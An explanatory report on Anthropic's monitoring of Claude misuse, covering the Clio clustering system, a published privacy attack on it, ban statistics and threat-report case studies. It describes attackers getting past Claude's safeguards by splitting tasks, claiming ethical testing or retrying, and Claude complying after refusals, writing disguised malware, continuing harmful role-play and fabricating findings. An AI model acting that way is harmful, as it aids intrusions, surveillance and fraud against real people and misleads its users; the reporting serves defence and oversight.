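# How Anthropic detects misuse of Claude and what it reports

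## How Anthropic looks for misuse, and how Clio works

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company whose main product is Claude, a family of large language models. People use Claude through a chat app, a coding agent named Claude Code, and an API that lets businesses build the model into their own software. Most users want help with code, writing or research, but a small minority want help breaking into networks, defrauding people or monitoring dissidents. Anthropic screens conversations for such misuse, bans accounts, publishes case studies of the misuse it finds, and sometimes passes information to the authorities.

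Unlike a company that sells word processors, Anthropic can learn that a customer has written a ransom note, because the text passes through systems it runs. But it can do so only by examining what its users write, and most of them have done nothing wrong. So it matters who or what examines the text, and what protects those users.

Anthropic gives two reasons for monitoring how people use Claude. First, it writes in the overview of its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that "we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services", and that the risks will grow with the models unless developers and society's defenders act. A company can't disclose misuse it hasn't detected, so this responsibility, if one accepts it, extends to monitoring. Second, when it introduced Clio, a system for summarising conversations in bulk, Anthropic argued that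 people use language models in so many ways that nobody can oversee them without knowing what those uses are, and that privacy makes this hard to find out. Anthropic thus concedes the main objection to monitoring, privacy, but claims that Clio's design gets around it.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits text to Claude, including customers of businesses that have built Claude into a product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party record of company terms. Under its universal standards, users may not break into computer systems without the owner's authorisation, develop weapons, run deceptive political campaigns, track people without their consent or generate sexually explicit content, among other things. The policy is less strict about advice in fields such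 as medicine, law and credit, but a qualified person must review the output before anyone relies on it.

The text of a request is often not enough to tell whether it breaks these rules. A security tester with the system owner's permission may make the same request as an intruder, and the policy allows the tester's work. Anthropic may also tailor the restrictions for certain government customers, and it revises the rules over time. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a revision that dealt with hacking and AI agents and took effect on 15 September 2025.

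When a user asks Claude for help getting into a company's network, a classifier (an automated model that screens for a given kind of content) may flag the exchange, and a real-time safeguard may block or limit the answer before any person has read it. Anthropic states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, and users with legitimate work in certain fields can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. For services that fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of proactive detection and reports from users.

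Human review comes next. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's paper on that system, describes a small number of designated staff who may read conversations flagged for violating the Usage Policy, in a secure environment and under privacy controls. These staff belonged to the team then called Trust and Safety and now called Safeguards.

When a case looks serious or organised, the Threat Intelligence team investigates. It gives actors it has seen abusing AI a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number and tries to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor did with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. That work seems very hard to do from summaries alone, so people probably read the conversations of users under investigation.

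Penalties range from a warning, through throttling, limits and suspension, to termination of the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that a banned user can appeal, and that the Safeguards team can then investigate why the account was disabled.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a page of its Transparency Hub, reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic counted 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025.

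Bans therefore rose almost eightfold in half a year, but the total is hard to interpret because it also includes accounts banned for signing up from an unsupported country or for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. One operator with a script can also account for thousands of bans. The appeals are a little more informative. About one in ten succeeded in early 2026, up from one in thirty in late 2025, so either the company made more mistakes that users could prove or its reviewers became more generous. Neither rate is an error rate for all bans, because about 96% of banned accounts never appealed, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those belonged to users who were banned by mistake and gave up.

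### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

A classifier looks for kinds of misuse that people have already thought of, mostly in one conversation at a time. If two hundred accounts each ask for a harmless list of keywords, no single request looks wrong. Anthropic built Clio ("Claude insights and observations") so that staff could see patterns across very many conversations without reading them. Since 2026 the company has called the research tool Anthropic Insights.

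In an invented example, Marta runs a bakery in Ghent. Over six messages, Claude helps her write a letter to her landlord, Mr Peeters, about a leaking roof. Her conversation is included in a random sample.

In the 2024 version, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the transcript and answers set questions about it. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a facet. Some facets are simple, such as the language or the number of turns, which a program can count without a model. For the facet "What is the user's overall request?" the model is instructed to leave out names, locations, contact details and all proper nouns. For Marta's conversation, the answer might be "to draft a letter asking a landlord to repair a roof". If the model has followed its instructions, this answer already omits Marta, Ghent and Mr Peeters.

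A second model converts that sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. An algorithm called k-means then picks k centre points and assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moving the centres to keep the total squared distance small. Marta's sentence is grouped with several hundred other complaints to landlords. Anthropic withholds its values of k because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic would go undetected by not forming its own cluster.

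Clio then discards any cluster with too few distinct accounts or too few conversations. For each remaining cluster, a larger model receives 50 random summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, and writes a two-sentence description and a short name, again under instructions to omit private details. Marta's cluster might get the name "Draft letters to landlords about repairs". Another model scores the description for privacy from 1, where the text could single out an individual, to 5, where it identifies nobody. A description that might narrow things down to a few thousand people scores 3 and passes. Claude then groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "Help with everyday correspondence", browse down to the landlord letters, and see how many there are without seeing that one is Marta's.

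Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a Clio run at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. The volume of conversations used to give users some privacy because staff could not read them all, but at that price it no longer does.

Anthropic's researchers first checked the stages by hand to see whether the clusters could be trusted. They read 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged as possibly harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The errors were usually in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left out some requests and kept the more harmful ones. Across 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

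Anthropic then tested the whole pipeline on artificial data. Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, which is the relevant test for misuse, accuracy fell to 84%. The paper attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which may also have made the test conversations worse. Both results probably overstate Clio's accuracy somewhat, because models from the same family both wrote and sorted the conversations.

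Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns outside researchers that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompts slightly favor clusters that clearly describe harm. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will do so. Worrying clusters are therefore reasonable leads to investigate, but their number is a poor measure of how common misuse is.

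### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic uses Clio for two purposes, with different levels of privacy. In a research run, staff study how people use Claude in aggregate, and everything in Marta's story applies. In a safety run, staff look for accounts to act against. For safety runs, Anthropic switches off two of Clio's four privacy layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and it can link the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio".

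In place of those layers, Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results of safety runs. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers may open the flagged conversations in it, under the same conditions as for any other flagged conversation. Safety runs also cover some API traffic, but Anthropic exempts trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which it does not store their prompts and outputs. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company takes no automated action based only on a Clio cluster. These are all internal rules, and users have to trust Anthropic that staff follow them.

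Anthropic also passes information from research to enforcement. In 2026 it let three outside groups design studies that its staff ran through the research version, and when such runs turn up violations, its standard practice is to give the aggregated data to the Safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The aggregated data doesn't name anyone, but it can help investigators decide where to look next.

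Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio's safety runs found a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke the Usage Policy, but the coordination did, so Anthropic removed the accounts. Another cluster revealed many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and a third led to people reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups text by meaning, it caught some cases that a search for matching strings would have missed. Staff also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign material, which the policy prohibited at the time.

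Clio also gave Anthropic a way to check its classifiers, which is perhaps more useful over time. Staff took 500,000 conversations, had Claude score each one for how concerning it was, and compared average scores with classifier flags for each cluster. The scores and flags agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, probably because CVs are full of personal details, along with security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of explicit material, and they flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. This check relied on another model's scores, although those scores had closely matched human ratings on the 200 hand-checked conversations (a rank correlation of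 0.84).

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use against a single user with a single catastrophic request. Its designers acknowledge this limitation. For such requests, Anthropic depends on its classifiers and on Claude's own refusals.

### How private is it?

In research runs, Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, and on tests of how often they don't. Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated auditor over 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw text and about 1.5% of the individual summaries. It rated none of the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see, below 4 for privacy. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the bad examples by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into clean descriptions. Leaks of that kind are among the easiest to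 spot.

Researchers at Google objected to the approach in 2025. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, point out that Clio's guarantee depends on how particular language models happen to behave, so it may not survive a change of model. They built an alternative on differential privacy, a mathematical definition of what an output may reveal. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and a procedure M. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

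Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With small ε and δ, the output looks nearly the same whether or not Marta's conversation was in the data, so nobody can learn much about her from it, whatever else they know. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the counts of keywords from a fixed list, and by writing each description only from the keywords that remain. This makes the descriptions vaguer and patchier.

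That left open whether Clio's informal protection fails in practice, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that it can. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. In their attack, an adversary plants conversations in the data and then reads the published clusters. The targets were 100 synthetic medical chats mixed into 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. The adversary knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to infer the disease.

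The headline result, that the attack extracted information from up to 65% of targets with nearly perfect precision, comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a model family its prompts weren't designed for. With Claude models, the adversary could be confident about 17 of the 100 targets, and was right about all 17. When it had to guess for every target, it was right about 39% of them, compared with 22% for an adversary who never saw Clio's output. The attack worked much less often on larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack worked on 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 chats, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000.

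The auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a target's disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the text contained no names or places and that age and gender are common attributes. Both are true, but an adversary who already knows whom they are looking for doesn't need a name.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but questioned how feasible the attack was. In the August 2026 appendix, it explained that it publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when Anthropic would sample. The conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster above the minimum size, and get past automated and human review. Anthropic calls this possible but "far out of proportion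 to the reward". It also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London, whose testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits and could not reidentify anyone. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially as a result.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack, and they seem right, because the testers received finished clusters and had no chance to plant anything. They add that outside researchers, or their acquaintances, may know a study's design in advance, and that the guarantee then rests on the difficulty of inserting perhaps millions of conversations, something malicious actors reportedly do already. Anthropic counters that researchers never run queries themselves and that staff review every study design. An ordinary user's risk from a published research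 run looks very small. The 2026 studies each drew on about 250,000 conversations, more than the largest test in which the attack still worked, and in that test it worked on two targets out of a hundred. But this estimate depends on how much effort attackers make, and it could change as the programme opens to more researchers.

Differential privacy would give stronger protection, but the evidence for it is not clear-cut. Against Urania with ε set to 25, the attack's precision with Claude models fell from 100% to 48%. But e^25 is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless, and any protection came from the noise itself. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that answered factual questions about a chat dataset with accuracy 12.7 points above the best earlier private method. However, it requires analysts to list their questions beforehand,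 and Anthropic built Clio for people who don't yet know what to ask. Peter Kairouz, an author of all three papers, works at Google Research, and Google competes with Anthropic. That is no reason to doubt the experiments, but it is relevant to the papers' recommendations.

None of these methods would help with enforcement, because differential privacy hides whether any one person is in the data, and a safety run is meant to find particular people. If a user's conversation lands in a suspicious cluster, the user's privacy depends on the limited number of staff who may open it and on their judgement once they do.

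## What the misuse reports of 2025 and 2026 found

Anthropic published its first report of misuse case studies in spring 2025, and most of what the public knows about the people it bans comes from this and later reports. For each case, Anthropic describes who the actor seems to be, what they used Claude for, how far they got and how it responded. The first report had four cases, and the September 2026 report had more than forty.

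### Influence for hire, extortion and fake employees

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) is dated March 2025, but the company posted it on 23 April. The main case was a business that sold political influence. Its operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and gave each account a persona with its own political leaning. Claude wrote comments for these personas in the right language. It also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real person's post.

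The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred to promote moderate views slowly and steadily. Anthropic thought the messages looked like those of a state-backed campaign but could not confirm that a state was paying.

The three smaller cases involved someone collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, fraudsters posing as recruiters to job-seekers in Eastern Europe, and a beginner building malware more advanced than they could have written alone. Anthropic had not confirmed that any of them succeeded.

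The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) were more serious. In one, a single criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking", a term used by security researchers.

Claude worked on every stage of the crime. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones and sorted the results by country. During the break-ins, it picked out the most important machines and collected login details. When security software blocked the criminal's tools, it wrote disguised versions. It then sorted the stolen files, which included patient records, bank details and export-controlled documents. It also studied each victim's finances, suggested how much to demand and wrote a ransom note to match.

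This criminal threatened to publish victims' files, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt the files and sell back the key. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, although Anthropic also writes that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

In a summary of the August report, Anthropic (2025) says it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, built a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and gave technical indicators to the authorities. It also argues that the attacks would otherwise have needed a team. That is plausible given 17 targets in a month, but it remains a judgement because nobody knows what this person could have done without Claude.

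The other main case concerned North Korea, which has for years placed workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. Workers had to code and write professional English to keep these jobs, so the regime used to train them for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University. This limited the number of workers it could place.

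Claude let people without that training pass technical interviews, deliver the work and answer their colleagues' messages. About 80% of their use of Claude looked like the daily work of someone who already had a job. In Anthropic's mock-ups of their questions, one worker asks how to use Outlook and another asks what a smiley face means.

Anthropic's conclusion that AI "has eliminated this constraint" is probably too strong. Well-trained workers who don't ask Claude for help would not appear in its data, and it has to infer what the others can't do from what they ask. Still, if people who ask such questions are keeping engineering jobs, the regime clearly needs less training per worker than it did.

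Anthropic also banned a person in Britain who used Claude to build several versions of ransomware and offered them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently could not write working ransomware without help.

### Spies, police and competitors

The September 2026 report describes activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude's abilities. Except in one copying case, the misuse involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

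One hacking case involved GTG-20006, an actor that Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, in line with public reporting. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and military drone makers. It took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

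Spies have long had to replace their malware once security companies learn to recognise it. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether its malware was being recognised and rebuild it until it no longer was, while the human operator mainly adjusted the workflows. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, because a new detection no longer holds attackers off for long. It qualifies this with "at least in theory", which seems right, since one well-resourced actor is weak evidence of how defenders will fare in general.

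Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units in Iran that it associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit used Claude for engineering work, which included a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed data into a central system that kept files on people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts.

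A single subscriber in Mali, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile operators. The platform can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, it does so without requiring a warrant, although Malian law requires a court order for some of the records.

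Anthropic banned the account, but the platform was already running on the customer's own machines with a locally installed language model, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance. Bans are more effective against people who need Claude every day, such as the North Korean workers, than against people who have used it to build something that runs without it.

Other cases involve copying Claude through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and companies do it legitimately with their own models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese technology group Alibaba ran a covert campaign of over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to collect its written-out reasoning and train Alibaba's Qwen models on it. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million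 exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool.

Other cases in this group exposed data from people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. DeepSeek also forwarded some of its customers' requests, and Xiaomi replayed its users' stored sessions through Claude to make training data. Anthropic therefore received names, email addresses and company data from these companies' users. One engineer's requests contained working passwords for several large Chinese companies, and another person's contained credentials for a Russian government database.

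Anthropic blames the three developers for this, with good reason if its account is accurate. But its own investigators then examined the material, and the company published descriptions of some of it, although the customers had not agreed to either.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest here that it lacks in the Iranian and Malian cases. Qwen competes with Claude, and once Alibaba copies an ability, customers can get it elsewhere for less. Anthropic argues that copying is a safety problem because a copied model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and its abilities can extend to hacking and biology even when the copied conversations contain little about either. That argument may well be sound, but the attributions to named competitors seem to depend largely on account data that only Anthropic holds, so they deserve more outside checking than they have had.

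### Where the safeguards failed

In the September report, Anthropic admits several failures. These admissions are fairly good evidence that the failures happened, because a company that sells safe models has little reason to invent them.

In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. The user tried again, and Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control, for example by questioning them or watching their movements. In a linked case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Claude refused the Iranian units' open requests for profiling and propaganda but built much of the surveillance software they asked for.

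A different Iranian actor was developing malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards did less well when the actor split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. A group in northern Yemen also split up its work on guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

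Complying after a refusal is a fault in Claude that better training might fix. Misuse split across separate requests is a harder problem. If someone asks for a login page on Monday and a script that forwards form entries on Thursday, neither request is objectionable, and a model that refused them would be useless to ordinary web developers. The harm is visible only when the requests are seen together, so Anthropic has to examine whole account histories, or many accounts at once, including more of what innocent users write.

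In one fraud case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

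### How far the cases generalise

Anthropic has become more careful about what it says its cases represent. In its first report, posted in April 2025, it called them "representative of broader patterns". In September 2026 it wrote that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. The later description is more believable, because Anthropic chose the forty-odd cases for being unusual, and it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone.

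A case study can establish that a type of misuse happens. If Anthropic's account is right, one consultant did build a national interception system with Claude. But the cases can't be used to estimate how common such projects are or what share of them Anthropic catches, because nobody knows how many exist. Some traffic is also harder to see than the rest. One relay, for instance, hid biological research behind a zero data retention agreement.

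Outsiders need evidence they can check to confirm even that a case happened. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) noted that the August 2025 report left out technical indicators such as network addresses or the attackers' prompts. In September 2026 Anthropic published domains, addresses and account names for many of its cases, which other companies can compare with their own records. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also described the method GTG-20006 used to steal from hotel guests. Outsiders still cannot check the conversations themselves, which remain with Anthropic.

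The same limits apply to the company's largest statistical study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

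An account entered the study only if Anthropic had caught it and had enough detail to classify what it did, so these findings may not hold for attackers in general. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers and half of them write malware. If Anthropic catches 40% of those who do and 20% of those who don't, its sample contains 200 malware writers and 100 others. Malware writers then make up 67% of the sample, although they are only 50% of the attackers. The real bias could be larger or smaller, or run the other way. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, acknowledges that the 832 accounts are "just a subset" of those banned. The counts are safer to rely on than the percentages because they can be read as minimums. At least 560 accounts used AI for malware.

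Guru and colleagues also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They read this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting attackers operating inside networks, the average case would look worse even if their behavior had not changed.

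Guru and colleagues add up scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. Adding the scores gives working malware a high score even when nobody has found a victim, which is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first. But a rise in the scores doesn't show that more attacks are succeeding, and the authors warn that the score doesn't predict success.

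### Cases that outsiders found first

How Anthropic learned of these cases gives some evidence of what it misses. Clio found a Russian-speaking malware developer, and automated checks banned two accounts of a North Korean hacking group before they had sent a prompt. But staff discovered the extortion of the 17 organisations through ad hoc threat hunting, a search that no routine alarm had triggered. They found a Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases the same way, and that campaign had lasted nine months.

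Leads in other cases came from outside the company. Public reporting led Anthropic to the North Korean workers. The research group All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

The most serious known example is an attack on Mexican government agencies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the Israeli security start-up Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material. Gambit reported that the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records and government employees' credentials. Claude at first warned that the requests looked malicious, and it objected when the attacker wanted to hide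 their tracks. It later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

The extent of the damage is disputed. SC Media reported that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit also had a reason to want publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. But Anthropic did not dispute that someone had misused Claude. Its representative told reporters that the attacker had kept probing until they got past Claude's guardrails, and that Claude still refused some requests during the campaign.

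Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, which suggests that its own monitoring had not stopped the attacker. According to the first reports, the campaign lasted about a month, but Gambit's full report of April 2026 dates it from late December to mid-February, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Classifiers may have flagged some of the conversations, but if so, nobody acted on the flags quickly enough. The September 2026 report covers these months, but its case studies do not include the Mexican attack.

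Anthropic could also use the cases that outsiders discover to estimate roughly what share of misuse it catches. Each time an outsider brings it a case, the company could record whether it had already banned the accounts involved. If it had already banned them in 15 cases out of 20, it would be catching about three-quarters of the kind of misuse that outsiders notice. Anthropic's threat reports don't include such a count, and even a good one would leave out operations that nobody has found.

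## The November 2025 espionage report and the dispute over its evidence

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies with little human help. Security researchers called the report marketing within days, and Anthropic answered questions about it in Congress within five weeks.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September and labelled the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, which would mean three to five organisations. At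 one technology company, the group had Claude search databases for proprietary information. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers that detect hacking and began work on an early warning system for autonomous attacks.

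Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave more of the timeline on 17 December, when he testified under oath to two House subcommittees. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, records him saying that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, after an automated check prompted staff to investigate. Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken that long. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude that it was doing ethical security testing. Two weeks is far shorter than the nine months of the earlier Chinese campaign against Vietnamese targets.

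### What "80 to 90%" measures

The group had built a software framework that gave Claude one task at a time, tracked the results and used them to set the next task. After an operator entered a target, several copies of Claude surveyed its network, looked for weak points, tried stolen login details and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. They often did this for several targets at once.

People decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and what data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. It uses this limited human role to distinguish the case from the extortion it had reported in August, where a person directed the operation throughout. GTG-1002's framework directed most of the operation between human approvals.

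Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It cites the operation's pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It adds that the amount of data going into Claude was out of proportion to the text coming out, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. This is good evidence that a program was operating Claude, but it doesn't support a specific percentage, because Anthropic never says what it counted.

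The human share of the work depends on whether it is measured by time or by important decisions. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spends two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude takes two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator takes five to twenty minutes. People did only about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples by time, which is less than Anthropic's own estimate, but they made nearly all of the most important decisions. Neither measure includes building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human work.

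Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she objected that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, or which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools. Klein gave some of this information in his interview. He said that after Claude had listed a target's systems, it did not start probing them until a person had reviewed the list, which is one reason Anthropic did not call the campaign fully automatic. He thought the work would have taken about ten people without Claude.

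Graham gave Congress the same estimate, a ten-person team managed by one operator, and called it preliminary. Anthropic hasn't published a method for this figure either, but it is easier to interpret because it is about the labour an attacker saves. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes the operation as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which seems to fit the evidence better than Anthropic's claim of an attack "largely executed without human intervention".

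Some of Claude's work was also worthless. Anthropic writes in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. If the 80 to 90% figure counts Claude's requests or hours, it includes work on false results. Anthropic mentions only occasional errors in the shorter post, which probably had more readers.

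Anthropic corrected that post the day after publishing it. The post had claimed that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack, but the correct figure was thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake mattered because speed was a large part of the evidence for autonomy. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can do it.

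### Missing indicators and the link to China

As in its August report, Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002, such as network addresses that defenders could look for. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained that little of the report could be verified, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

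Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Sharing the indicators may well have protected the recipients, but people and organisations without access could not use them to defend themselves or to check that the campaign had happened as described.

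The security company Volexity had published indicators in October for a suspected Chinese group that used language models, although Anthropic might reasonably have feared that publishing its own would reveal to the attackers which of their servers it knew about. With the indicators, a victim could also check its own logs and publicly confirm a break-in. However, Anthropic did not name the 30 organisations, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out.

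The November report attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gave no grounds for the attribution. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, called the accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). China has often rejected such accusations, so the denial is weak evidence either way. But Lin was right that Anthropic had shown the public no evidence.

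Klein and Graham later gave some reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked roughly from nine to six, took lunch breaks, had weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

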